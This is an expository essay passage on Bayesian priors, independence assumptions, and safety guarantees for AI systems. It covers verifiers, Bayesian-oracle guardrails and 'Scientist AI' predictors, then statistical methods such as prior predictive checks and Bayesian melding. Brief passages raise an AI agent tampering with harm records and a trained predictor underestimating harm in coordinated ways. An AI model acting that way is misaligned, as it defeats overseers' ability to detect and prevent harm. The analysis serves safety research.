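### Guaranteed safe AI

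Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone cannot show that an advanced AI system is safe, because testers may miss the failures that matter. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, and users still found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee, which needs three components:

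- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The guarantee is relative to the world model. A sound verifier never reports a limit lower than the probability of harm within the model, but it can still report a very low limit for a dangerous system if the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that every safety strategy relies on some assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

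They also want the world model to include uncertainty about itself, so that the guarantee weakens when the model is less reliable. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and n is 1,000, this lower bound is about 90%. Someone still has to supply ε, and that number has to account for mistakes nobody has thought of.

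### World models written by language models

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. This may be impossible for an AI system that deals with the world economy or an ecosystem. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss, among other alternatives, having large language models write the world model as a set of probabilistic programs. A probabilistic program is code in which some lines draw a random value from a stated distribution, and these distributions are the model's priors.

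Machine-written programs could scale well as world models because AI systems would do most of the work, and people could read the programs. Dalrymple and colleagues rate approaches to world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. They put this approach at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the programs, and expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main challenges.

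The easiest prior to write for one module of a large program refers only to that module. An auditor who reads the modules one at a time will find each prior reasonable, as with the priors on single branches of an evolutionary tree. The concern about machine-written world models is an inference from the mathematics in the earlier sections. The 1,000-site example below is a calculation, not a test of a real program.

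*Semantic Bayesian World Models* (Soru, 2026), a vision paper, proposes dividing the work of setting priors even further. Many organisations would publish their beliefs on the web in a shared vocabulary, and an AI agent would combine them. For example, a security camera records a person with a box at the gate late at night, and the agent must decide whether this is a courier or a burglar. The police supply the burglary rate, the carrier supplies its usual delivery hours, and the house next door supplies signs that the neighbours are at home. Soru counts it as an advantage that these parties never have to build a model together.

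But burglars may prefer streets where people are away, and neither the police nor the neighbours have much reason to publish how the two facts are related. Soru allows for conditional probabilities, so it could represent this connection if somebody supplied it. It also requires coherence, so a statement can't be more probable than one it implies. This rules out some contradictions between publishers, but it doesn't determine how strongly most facts depend on one another.

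### A thousand sites

Suppose a company runs 1,000 sites, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The company can cope with a few failures, but 50 or more in one year would be a disaster. Here are two short programs a language model might write. The symbol ~ means "draw at random from", and Bernoulli(rate) gives a failure with probability rate.

```
SEPARATE RATES
for each site i:
    rate[i] ~ Beta(0.5, 49.5)
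    fails[i] ~ Bernoulli(rate[i])

SHARED RATE
rate ~ Beta(0.5, 49.5)
for each site i:
    fails[i] ~ Bernoulli(rate)
```

The programs differ only in whether the line that draws the rate is inside the loop. Both use the same, quite vague prior on the rate. Its mean is 1%, but the rate has a 50% chance of being below 0.5% and about a 2.5% chance of being above 5%.

| Prediction for one year | Separate rates | Shared rate |
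|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given site fails | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that two given sites both fail | 0.010% | 0.029% |
| Expected number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Chance of no failures | 0.004% | 22% |
| Chance of 50 or more failures | about 10⁻¹⁹ | 2.7% |

The programs look the same at any single site. Even for a pair of sites, the shared rate produces a correlation between failures of only about 0.02. Across 1,000 sites, that correlation makes the standard deviation of the total four to five times as large and raises the chance of disaster from practically zero to 1 in 37.

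Engineers rely on independence in the same way when they add backups. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that if two redundant components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, the chance that both fail is at most 1/n². Their example is a self-driving car that detects objects with several kinds of sensor. If ten sensors each fail independently 1% of the time, all ten fail together with probability 10⁻²⁰. If they share one unknown failure rate with the prior above, the probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹², hundreds of millions of times as high.

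### Why a correct verifier certifies the wrong model

The verifier needs an upper limit on the probability that X, the number of failures, is at least 50. For any positive number t, this probability is no greater than the expected value of exp(tX), divided by exp(50t). When the sites fail independently, the expected value is a product of 1,000 equal factors:

P(X ≥ 50) ≤ (0.99 + 0.01eᵗ)¹⁰⁰⁰ / e⁵⁰ᵗ

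The limit is lowest when eᵗ is about 5.2, which gives 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁸. This is the Chernoff bound. Every step is valid for the program with separate rates, so a correct verifier will certify that the chance of disaster is below 10⁻¹⁷. The proof fails for the program with a shared rate because the expected value is not a product, and the verifier would have to report a chance of at least 2.7%.

A verifier could also avoid assuming independence. Given only that each site has a 1% chance of failing, the best limit it can prove is 20%. The true probability reaches that limit if 50 sites chosen at random fail together in one year out of five and none fail in the other years, since each site then fails 1% of the time. If every pair of sites is also known to be independent, a standard inequality lowers the limit to 0.6%. Getting down to 10⁻¹⁸ requires independence among all 1,000 sites at once, which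 nobody could establish by checking pairs.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this. They want world models to handle Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that the modeller can't express as a single probability distribution. A model of human behaviour, for example, could list a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier would have to prove safety for each one. This would also work for the 1,000 sites if the set included a shared cause. But too broad a set could make the guarantee too weak to accept, such as a guarantee that disaster strikes at most one year in five.

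Giving the alternative model an ordinary probability also helps a lot. If the company assigns 1% to the shared rate and 99% to separate rates, the chance of disaster is 1% of 2.7%, or about 1 in 3,700. Nearly all of that chance comes from the shared-rate model, so the calculation that produced 10⁻¹⁸ hardly matters any more, and the company would learn more from asking whether 1% is the right weight.

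### Data that could tell the two models apart

Records from a single site can never distinguish the two programs, however many years the records cover, because both programs give one site the same prior. If a site fails once in its first year, both programs raise its estimated failure rate from 1% to 2.9%. The program with a shared rate also raises the estimate for every other site to 2.9%, while the program with separate rates leaves the others at 1%.

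A single year's total across all the sites is therefore much more informative. Exactly ten failures would be about five times as probable with separate rates. With a shared rate, no failures would be about 5,000 times as probable, and 30 failures would be more than 30,000 times as probable. A company that had written both programs could usually settle the question quickly.

A company that had written only the program with separate rates would learn very little. Suppose 50 sites fail in the first year. The program raises the estimated rate for those 50 sites to 2.9% and lowers it slightly for the other 950, so it predicts about 11 failures in the second year. The verifier would then certify that the chance of another disaster is below 10⁻¹⁶. With a shared rate, the same data would imply about 48 failures in the second year and a chance of over 40% of another disaster. If 50 sites failed every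 year, the program with separate rates would need 50 years of records before it predicted even 30 failures. As with the ten towns, the evidence is divided among many separate unknowns.

The data also help less if the common cause is rare. Suppose that in one year out of 40, a common fault raises every site's chance of failure to 10%, and that in all other years the sites fail independently with a chance of 0.77%. Each site's average is still 1%, and the chance of disaster is about 2.5% a year. But there is a 78% chance that ten years of records contain no bad year, and so no sign of the common fault. The company would have to wait more than 27 years to have an even chance of seeing it. It would do better to find out whether the sites run the same software, depend on the same supplier or draw power from the same grid.

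### Fertility forecasts for regions

Demographers have compared forecasts of this kind with what happened. The United Nations uses a Bayesian model to make probabilistic forecasts of each country's fertility rate. The original version treated different countries' forecast errors as independent, given the model's shared parameters. This assumption does not cause problems when forecasting a single country, but the UN also wanted forecasts for whole regions, and fertility in neighbouring countries often departs from the forecasts in the same direction.

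*Regional Probabilistic Fertility Forecasting by Modeling Between-Country Correlations* (Fosdick and Raftery, 2014) lets the correlation between two countries' forecast errors depend on whether they share a border, had the same colonial ruler after 1945, or belong to the same UN region. In regional forecasts for 1990 to 2010, the share of actual values that fell inside the forecast intervals was closer to the stated probability with these correlations than under the original model.

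In an invented region of 20 equally weighted countries whose errors have pairwise correlations of 0.3, the standard deviation of the region's error is about 2.6 times what it would be if the errors were independent. A 90% interval for the region that assumes independence would contain the true value less than half of the time, even if the intervals for all 20 countries were correct.

Fosdick and Raftery could check regional forecasts because new fertility figures keep coming in for every region. Nobody can check a claimed disaster probability of 10⁻¹⁸ this way, but forecasters can test the same model on less extreme totals, such as how often 10 or 20 sites fail in one year. If the model gets those wrong, they have no reason to trust its probability for 50 failures.

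### A harm bound that depends on the prior

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) try to get a safety guarantee without knowing which world model is right. They start with a list of theories, each with a prior weight. Each theory gives a probability of harm for any action an AI agent might take, and a guardrail blocks an action if the estimated probability of harm is too high.

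The theories have been compared to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the member who is right may lose. If it always follows the member who predicts the most harm, it will never underestimate the danger but may forbid almost everything. The proposed guardrail therefore considers pessimistic theories only if they are plausible enough given the data.

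This works only if the true theory stays plausible. Let w be its prior weight. Bengio and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δw, however many observations arrive. The proof looks at 1 divided by this posterior probability. Under the true theory, that number does not increase on average, so it has at most a chance δ of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ. A first bound on harm follows:

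true probability of harm ≤ the largest value of (posterior probability of a theory × its probability of harm) / (δw)

For example, suppose δ is 5% and one theory has a posterior probability of one half and predicts a 0.1% chance of harm. If no other theory has a larger product of these two probabilities, the bound is 2% when w is one half. When w is 1 in 1,000, the bound is 10, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

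The second bound is tighter. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm among these theories as the bound. If α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound is never lower than the true probability of harm. The user doesn't know which theory is true, so has to guess how small w might be.

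In a world model made of many modules, w can be extremely small. Suppose there are 1,000 modules, each with a normal version and a faulty one, and the prior gives each module a 1% chance of being faulty, independently. A complete theory specifies which version of each module is present. The theory in which every module is normal has the highest weight, at only about 0.00004. A theory in which 50 particular modules are faulty has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁰⁴, and α would have to be smaller still. If the prior instead gave a 1% probability to a single cause that makes those 50 modules faulty and leaves the other 950 normal, w would be 0.01, and α could be nearly 0.0005.

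Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simple game. An agent chooses among ten actions with unknown average rewards, and the game ends in an explosion if a reward is too high. The 1,024 possible descriptions of the rewards all have the same prior weight. The guardrail's estimate is then guaranteed to be high enough at least 1 − 1,024α of the time. This is about 90% if α is 0.0001, but there is no guarantee if α is above 0.001.

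Over 10,000 rounds of the game, a guardrail with α close to 0 rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions, and the agent died often. When α was large, the guardrail's estimates were high enough more often than guaranteed, but this was due to the safer actions. The guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions with a true harm probability of one half.

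More data does not always make up for a poor prior. Bengio and colleagues also prove that if the observations are independent draws from one distribution, and the list of theories is countable and includes the true one, the posterior converges to the truth. After enough observations, a cautious but plausible theory will never underestimate the harm. But the theorem gives no figure for how many observations are enough. It also does not cover uncountable sets of theories, for which Bengio and colleagues cite Freedman's counterexamples.

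They also describe two theories that ordinary data cannot separate. In one, the harm variable means that harm has occurred, and in the other, that somebody has recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same observations, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their priors. The difference would matter a great deal if an AI agent could tamper with the records. A small enough α will probably keep both theories on the list, and the guardrail could then block the first attempt at tampering.

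Bengio and colleagues list the need for complete theories as an open problem. They hope for bounds that need only a partial theory, such as a cautious account of what could go wrong. For the 1,000 sites, a partial theory might be only that they all run the same software and a bad update could stop them all. A company can discuss how likely that is, but nobody can assign a sensible prior weight to a complete description of 1,000 modules.

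### Predictors without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. It would generate many theories, weight them by Bayes' theorem and average their predictions. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability. The choice of description language is an open question, and a theory that is short in one language may be long in another.

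The average works well for the 1,000 sites if both programs are on the list. The two programs have the same lines in a different order, so a prior based on length gives them nearly equal weight, and the chance of disaster before any data is about 1.3%. The 2025 paper similarly argues that if two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, the AI system should average them, whereas ordinary training may settle on either one arbitrarily. But a common cause that takes longer to describe gets much less weight. If the description needs 30 extra bits, its prior weight falls by a factor of about a billion, and the average chance of disaster stays close to zero until data support the common cause.

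The average also covers only the theories the system can find. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have so far tried these methods only on specialised theories with short descriptions, and that nobody has yet shown how to scale them up. A neural network would generate the theories, and its training may give it an implied prior that nobody chose, as happened with the networks trained on synthetic data.

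*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the argument mathematically. Its Predictor is a neural network trained to match the Bayesian posterior for a fixed prior and data set, and the training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. The prior must give positive probability to every causal model, and the random noise in those models must be independent. The 1,000 sites can still be dependent, because a causal model can include one noisy variable that affects them all, but the prior has to give such models enough weight.

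The paper describes this prior as broad and neutral, and suggests that under a broad prior, mechanisms that could sustain a difficult and harmful course of events should be rare, because most mechanisms lack the necessary coordination. The same effect made high bicycle ownership across all ten towns so improbable. This argument is reassuring if harm requires many separate coincidences, but it offers little reassurance about harm that one common cause could bring about.

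The paper uses this intuition mainly to argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. A dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. In the simplest version of the argument, the Predictor's error points in a random direction in d dimensions, and it is dangerous only if a large enough share of its squared length lies in m particular dimensions. The average share is m/d, which is 0.01% when d = 1,000,000 and m = 100. For those values, the paper's formula gives a probability below 10⁻⁷⁸⁰⁰ that the share is 1% or more.

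The geometry is nearly the same as for the lists of treatment and outcome coefficients, and the argument has the same weakness. Suppose one Predictor in 1,000 generally tends to underestimate risk, strongly enough to put 1% of its squared error in the dangerous dimensions. Then the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at least 1 in 1,000, however large d is. Such a tendency seems possible because the same network weights produce all the answers.

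Bengio and colleagues assume that dangerous Predictors are rare, rather than relying on purely random directions. They warn that this assumption can fail if dangerous errors align with changes to the Predictor that hardly affect its training score. To check whether training makes dangerous Predictors more common, they suggest comparing Predictors with similar scores and testing whether any information available to the training process predicts which ones are dangerous on some substitute measure.

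Even if training succeeds, the guarantee is relative to the posterior, not the real world. The paper treats as a separate question whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards. More computing power only brings the Predictor closer to the posterior. If the prior included only the program with separate rates, an honest Predictor with no data would put the chance of disaster at about 10⁻¹⁹, and longer training would only bring it closer to that figure.

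## Checking implied priors and setting priors on outcomes

Before collecting any data, a company could run its program for 1,000 sites many times, look at the totals, and find that the program nearly rules out a disaster. If the totals are implausible, the company can revise the joint prior and run the program again, or it can start with a prior on the total and work backwards to the sites.

### Prior predictive simulation

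The first approach is prior predictive simulation, which has five steps:

1. List the derived quantities that matter. These usually include totals, averages, the largest single value, differences between large groups, and any outcome that would do serious harm.
2. Draw a complete set of parameters from the joint prior, generate a data set from it, and calculate every quantity on the list. Repeat this some thousands of times.
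3. Compare the results with outside knowledge, such as physical limits, records of similar cases or expert opinion.
4. Change the number of parameters and run the simulation again.
5. Revise the joint prior wherever the results are implausible, and start over.

Gelman and colleagues put the comparison as a question: "Could this prior generate the type of data we expect to see?"

The fourth step can expose an assumption of independence that a single simulation leaves hidden. The table gives the standard deviation of the yearly number of failures, divided by the expected number, for two programs, one that gave sites separate rates and one that gave them a shared rate.

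| Number of sites | Separate rates | Shared rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 1.4 |

An engineer may have no opinion on whether 0.31 is right for 1,000 sites, but would probably object to a program in which opening more sites makes the overall failure rate almost perfectly predictable.

Changing the number of parameters also reveals a problem with heavy-tailed priors. A half-Cauchy prior with scale 1, a common choice for an unknown standard deviation, gives it a little over a 1% chance of exceeding 50. If a model has 100 such standard deviations with independent priors, there is a 72% chance that at least one exceeds 50. Gelman and colleagues therefore advise against giving many parameters heavy-tailed priors.

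### Air pollution and child neglect

*Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (Gabry, Simpson and colleagues, 2017) applies the method to a model that combines satellite estimates of fine particles in the air with readings from ground monitors. Vague priors produced simulated data that the paper calls "completely impossible". Tighter priors were far better, but still produced some concentrations above 22,000 micrograms per cubic metre, when yearly averages in the most polluted cities are around 100.

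A simplified model shows how this happens. In it, the logarithm of the concentration on the ground equals a slope times the logarithm of the satellite estimate, so the two agree when the slope is 1. Where the satellite estimate is 50 micrograms per cubic metre, a slope of 10 implies a concentration of 50¹⁰, or about 100,000 tonnes of dust in every cubic metre. That slope is only one standard deviation from the mean under a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, but the problem is not apparent until the prior is converted into concentrations. A prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 still gives a 6% chance of a concentration above 22,000 micrograms per cubic metre at the same satellite estimate. That may be good enough, because every monitor provides evidence about the same slope and the data will soon correct it.

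*Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, part of the documentation for the Bayesian analysis program Stan, recommends looking for extreme values in the simulated data, which can reveal a prior that is too weak, too strong or in the wrong place. The simulations do not have to match the real data, which the analyst has not yet used.

Sometimes only experts can judge whether simulated cases are plausible. The blog post *The Prior* describes a two-day meeting of social workers, lawyers and judges who wanted to predict when a court would find that a child had been neglected. They scored each case from 1 (full provision) to 5 (essentially none) on shelter, food, clothing, education and supervision. After the experts agreed on a draft rule, the organisers used it to invent cases overnight. The next day the experts judged these cases, compared their judgements with the rule, and revised both. Their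 final rule was to predict a finding of neglect if a case had at least one 5 or at least three 4s.

If all combinations of scores were equally likely, this rule would predict neglect in 71% of cases. So the experts also had to think about how common each kind of case was, and the invented cases helped them do so. The exercise cost at least $20,000, and the post's author never learned how well the rule worked.

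### Starting from the share of variation explained

Analysts who know roughly what an outcome should look like can put a prior on it directly. In linear regression, a convenient outcome is R², the share of the variance in the data that the predictors explain. If the p predictors are uncorrelated and standardised, and the noise has variance 1, then

R² = Σβⱼ² / (Σβⱼ² + 1)

Under independent standard normal priors, the sum of the squared coefficients is about p, so R² is about p/(p + 1), which is 0.91 with ten predictors and 0.99 with 100. With 100 predictors, the prior probability that they explain less than 90% of the variance is about 10⁻³⁴. Few people who collect 100 measurements on each patient expect them to predict the outcome that well.

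*Bayesian Regression Using a Prior on the Model Fit* (2016) introduced the R2-D2 prior, which begins with R² and works back to the coefficients. *Dependency-Aware Shrinkage Priors for High Dimensional Regression* (2025) sets out a version with normal coefficients:

R² ~ Beta(a₁, a₂)
ω² = R² / (1 − R²)
(φ₁, …, φₚ) ~ Dirichlet(a, …, a)
βⱼ ~ N(0, σ²φⱼω²)

Here σ² is the noise variance, ω² is the total variance of the signal relative to the noise, and φⱼ is predictor j's share of that total. If the R² drawn from the prior is 0.2, ω² is 0.25, and with 100 predictors sharing it equally, each coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.05 times the noise standard deviation. If R² is 0.8, that multiple rises to 0.2. The coefficients therefore tend to be large or small together, which keeps R² uncertain however many predictors there are. The implied prior on R² matches the chosen Beta distribution only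 approximately, because the coefficients drawn may be larger or smaller than their variances suggest.

The Dirichlet parameter a controls how evenly the predictors share the signal. With a = 0.25, the value in the 2025 paper, seven or eight predictors out of 100 typically receive half of the total variance. Choosing a small a therefore means assuming that a few predictors account for most of the signal.

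Riha and colleagues found that large models predict well with some priors, including this one. With independent normal priors, the predictions got worse as they added more of the 30 relevant predictors to the model.

The same prior can handle terms that the analyst constructs, such as those of a polynomial fitted to approximate a slow computer simulation from its uncertain inputs. With ten inputs and a total degree of up to five, the polynomial has 3,003 terms, too many for an analyst to have an opinion about each coefficient. *A fully Bayesian sparse polynomial chaos expansion approach with joint priors* (2022) uses R2-D2 because one prior on R² restrains all the coefficients except the constant. The analyst has to standardise the terms or adjust for their scale, because variance depends on units: a length in centimetres has 10,000 times the variance of the same length in metres. *Proximal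 R2 Priors for Structured Variance Allocation* (2026) defines each term's scale by its average square, so that a term's share of the signal does not depend on its units.

Dividing the total explained variance among predictors also involves beliefs. Under a Dirichlet distribution, a larger share for one predictor always makes the others' shares smaller on average, so the prior can't express the belief that two related predictors tend to matter together. *Generalized Decomposition Priors on R2* (2024) replaces the Dirichlet with a logistic-normal distribution. The analyst draws normal numbers, which may be correlated, takes their exponentials and divides each by their sum. Neither distribution describes how the coefficients relate to those of another model, so selection bias still needs its own prior.

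A more general outcome is the distance between the model and a simpler one. Gelman and colleagues credit Simpson and others with using this distance to set priors that guard against overfitting, where a complicated model predicts new data worse than a simpler version of itself. Under 100 independent standard normal priors, the probability that every coefficient lies within 0.1 of zero is about 10⁻¹¹⁰, so these priors practically rule out the simpler model. A prior on the distance can give reasonable probability to distances near zero. But Gelman and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to define distance properly for most models.

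### Two priors on the same whales

Researchers who use simulation models often have opinions about both the inputs and the outputs. For example, the International Whaling Commission needed to know how many bowhead whales Inuit hunters could take without making the population shrink. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) explains that scientists had traditionally forecast the population with a model that adds births and subtracts natural deaths and kills. The inputs include fertility and death rates at each age, all uncertain, and the outputs are future numbers of whales.

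A joint prior on the inputs implies a prior on the number of whales. Biologists may also have a direct prior on that number, based on other evidence, which may disagree with the implied one. According to Raftery, the Commission's scientists asked in 1991 for a way to take full account of uncertainty in both inputs and outputs, and the Commission's 1994 assessment used a Bayesian method developed afterwards.

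Wolpert pointed out in 1995 that the first method was flawed because its results depended on how the researchers wrote the model's parameters, as *Embedding Population Dynamics Models in Inference* (2007) reports. For example, suppose the side of the square from the beginning has a uniform prior between 0 and 1 metre, and somebody else gives the area a uniform prior between 0 and 1 square metre. To combine them, an analyst multiplies the two densities and keeps only the pairs in which the area equals the side squared. This gives the side a 1/2 chance of exceeding half a metre. If the second person had stated the same belief in terms of the square root of the area, the calculation would have given 3/4.

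Poole and Raftery (2000), in *Inference for deterministic simulation models*, replaced this with Bayesian melding. Write p\*(g) for the prior that the inputs imply for an output g, and q(g) for the direct prior. The pooled prior is

p̃(g) ∝ p\*(g)^α × q(g)^(1−α)

where the weight α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 1/2, the square's side has a 65% chance of exceeding half a metre, whichever way the second person states the belief.

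As an invented example, suppose the inputs imply a whale population with a mean of 12,000 and a standard deviation of 3,000, the direct prior has a mean of 7,000 and a standard deviation of 1,500, and both are normal. With equal weights, the pooled prior has a mean of 8,000 and a standard deviation of about 1,900. It is wider than the direct prior alone, which is sensible when two sources disagree.

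The analyst then converts the pooled prior into a prior on the inputs. *Probabilistic projections of HIV prevalence using Bayesian melding* (2007) applies the method to an epidemic model, for which experts could set plausible limits on HIV prevalence. The analyst draws many sets of inputs, runs the model on each, and uses the results to estimate p\*. The analyst then weights each set by p̃(g)/p\*(g), multiplied by the likelihood once there are data. Sets that lead to the same output keep their relative probabilities. *Latent Bayesian melding for integrating individual and population models* (2015) describes the derivation as heuristic when several sets of inputs can produce one output, although keeping the relative probabilities is a natural choice.

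The method does not determine α, although setting it to 0 gives the output exactly its direct prior. The analyst also has to estimate p\* from simulations, which is hardest in the tails, where there are few draws. Manderson and Goudie (2020), in *A numerically stable algorithm for integrating Bayesian models using Markov melding*, studied a related method that joins several models through a shared quantity. They found that errors in the estimated prior made the computation unstable, and reduced the problem by drawing extra samples weighted towards the tails.

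The bowhead population grew substantially while the hunt continued. That is a good outcome, though it can't show how much the melding contributed.

### Priors on how an economy behaves

Central banks use models of the whole economy with dozens of parameters, such as how often firms change their prices. In 2008, Del Negro and Schorfheide proposed that economists derive the priors for some of these parameters from beliefs about the economy's long-run ratios and about how much output, inflation and similar quantities vary. They showed that the choice of prior affected conclusions about how slowly prices and wages adjust. In 2013, Andrle and Benes extended the idea to "system priors", which are priors on a model's behaviour. An economist might have a view on the sacrifice ratio, the amount of output a country loses when it lowers inflation by one percentage point, without having a view on any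 parameter that determines it.

To add such a belief, the economist multiplies the prior on the parameters by a factor that favours plausible behaviour:

new prior(θ) ∝ p(θ) × q(g(θ))

The resulting prior on g is proportional to p\*(g) × q(g), rather than q(g) alone, so it still includes the old implied prior p\*. For example, if the parameter is a square's side and q is uniform over its area, q is constant and leaves the prior unchanged. An economist who wants a particular prior on the sacrifice ratio therefore has to divide by p\*, as in melding with α = 0, or at least simulate the new prior to see what it implies.

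### Neutral about one quantity, informed about another

In *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (1996), Kass and Wasserman reviewed many rules meant to produce a neutral prior for any outcome automatically, and took it for granted that "noninformative" has no unique meaning. They report that Jeffreys came to regard priors as conventions that scientists might agree on, like weights and measures. They found Jeffreys's rules reasonable when data are plentiful, but thought it dangerous to rely on any default when there are few data for each parameter.

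One family of rules selects reference priors, which maximize the information the analyst can expect to gain from the data. For all the parameters together, with a lot of data, this gives Jeffreys's prior. José Bernardo and James Berger developed a version for a single parameter of interest. Clarke and Wasserman (1993), in *Noninformative Priors and Nuisance Parameters*, showed that the aim of learning as much as possible about one parameter conflicts with the aim of learning as much as possible about all of them together.

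In their example, each spore germinates with probability p, and each one that germinates bends in a certain direction with probability q. The analyst wants to know q. Only spores that germinate can bend, so an experiment with 100 spores reveals the most about q if all of them germinate. A prior meant to be as neutral as possible about q, by maximising the expected information about it, therefore puts almost all its probability on p = 1, where every spore germinates.

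Clarke and Wasserman propose a compromise prior that maximises the expected information about q minus a penalty for departing from Jeffreys's prior, where the analyst has to choose the size of the penalty. With a very small penalty the prior still concentrates on p = 1, and with a larger one it is nearly Jeffreys's prior. They warn of "a hidden cost to tailoring a prior to a specific parameter", which is likely to be large when a model has many parameters, and add that real problems rarely have only one parameter of interest.

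Sometimes no prior can be completely neutral, even when experts don't disagree. Biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees want to know which species form a clade, a group that contains all the descendants of one ancestor. Steel and Pickett proved in 2006 that with five or more species, no prior on trees makes all possible clades equally probable.

With five species, the 25 possible clades of two, three or four members can't all be equally probable. Every tree in which each ancestor splits in two contains exactly three of these clades, so each clade would need a probability of 3/25, or 12%. Ten of the 25 have three members, so their probabilities would add up to 1.2. But a tree of five species can contain at most one clade of three, so those probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

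Treating all trees as equally likely does not avoid the problem. With 20 species, any particular pair then has a 1 in 37 chance of being a clade, while any particular group of ten has about a 1 in 360,000 chance. The biologist has to decide whether to be neutral about trees or about something else, and should know which clades that choice makes more probable.

### What simulation misses

Prior predictive simulation can reveal problems only in the quantities the analyst checks. For example, an analyst who checks the total number of failures but never compares the northern sites with the southern ones will not notice that the prior makes the two halves nearly identical. Gelman and colleagues say they know of no general technique for finding such problems in complex hierarchical models, and suggest relying on common sense and knowledge of the subject.

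Rare events are hard to check even when they are on the list. If a program produces no disasters in 10,000 runs, the probability of disaster could be anything up to about 0.03%. That is too few runs to distinguish 10⁻⁵ from 10⁻¹⁹, and reweighting them doesn't help, because there are no disasters to give more weight to. The spread of the ordinary totals is more useful, since a few hundred runs are enough to tell a standard deviation of 3 from one of 14. The company can also work backwards, by asking what would have to happen for 50 sites to fail (with separate rates, only 50 unrelated failures would do it) and how probable the program makes that.

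Simulating from the prior also doesn't show which implied beliefs the data will correct. Gelman and colleagues imagine 75 trials with an unknown probability of success. If 40 succeed, a uniform prior and Jeffreys's prior both give an estimate of 0.53. If all 75 succeed, the estimated probability of failure is 1.3% under the uniform prior and 0.7% under Jeffreys's prior, so the choice of prior matters to anyone who cares about the failure rate. Analysts can check for this problem in advance by fitting the model to simulated data sets, including extreme ones, under several priors.

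A prior that barely affects a parameter's estimate can also strongly affect the weight a model receives in model averaging. Gelman and colleagues note that widening a parameter's prior standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 may leave its posterior practically unchanged while reducing the probability of the data under the whole model by a factor of about ten. An analyst who averages several models would then give this one about a tenth as much weight relative to the others, and plots of the posterior would not show why.

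### Sets of priors

If no single prior is neutral, the analyst could use many and report the range of answers, as in the earlier reliability study with conflicting tests. For the 1,000 sites, a set of priors containing both programs gives a chance of disaster between 10⁻¹⁹ and 2.7%.

Peter Walley showed in the 1990s that a set of priors can be broad enough to represent no initial opinion and still produce useful estimates once there are data. For example, we could estimate the share of households in one town that own a bicycle using every prior of the form Beta(2t, 2(1 − t)) with t between 0 and 1. Before any data, the estimates range from 0 to 1. After we observe ten households that all own a bicycle, they range from 0.83 to 1. Each prior has only as much influence as observations of two households, so the data soon outweigh them all.

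If the interviewer records the wrong answer 5% of the time, the range after ten positive answers is still from 0 to 1, and it would be the same after ten million. The set includes priors with t extremely close to 0, which put almost all their probability on practically nobody owning a bicycle. When answers were always right, a single owner was enough to refute this. With errors, every positive answer could be the interviewer's mistake. Enough positive answers will eventually overturn any one prior, but for any number of answers the set contains another prior that they barely change. Piatti, Zaffalon, Trojani and Hutter proved a general result of this kind in 2009. If every observation is possible whatever the truth is, a set of priors that starts out nearly ignorant in this sense stays that way however much data is collected.

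The analyst can restore learning by excluding the most extreme priors. If t must lie between 0.01 and 0.99, ten positive answers raise even the lowest estimate to about 0.8. But the limits on t are themselves a belief, and the analyst needs such a belief because almost all real measurements contain errors.

### Does a tuned prior still express a belief?

The priors on R², whale numbers and the sacrifice ratio all start from a particular outcome. Ritov accepts that such priors can give good answers but denies that they are beliefs. He distinguishes subjective Bayesians, whose prior is what they believe before seeing the data, from formal ones, who choose a prior because it is standard or performs well. He argues that in models with very many parameters, priors that work well often depend on the question, the penalty for errors and the sample size. Someone with one set of beliefs should not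 need a different prior for each question about the same data.

A standard regression problem illustrates his point. Suppose there are 10,000 possible predictors and the analyst expects a modest number of them to matter. There are more than 10³³ ways to choose ten predictors, and some of those choices will fit the data well by chance. One well-studied kind of prior guards against this by making each additional predictor less probable by a factor that grows with the number of candidates. If the factor is 10,000, the prior assigns a 99.99% probability to no predictor mattering at all. The estimates may be excellent, but an analyst who believed that would not have run the study.

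A similar difficulty is that the best number of coefficients to estimate depends on the sample size. If the coefficients, ordered by size, shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, that number is roughly the square root of the number of observations, or about 32 with 1,000 observations and 1,000 with a million. Ritov asks how an analyst could justify changing a prior because more data arrived than expected. This seems a fair objection to some common priors, but not to all. He mentions drawing coefficients of steadily decreasing size and shuffling them, and such a prior need not change with the sample size.

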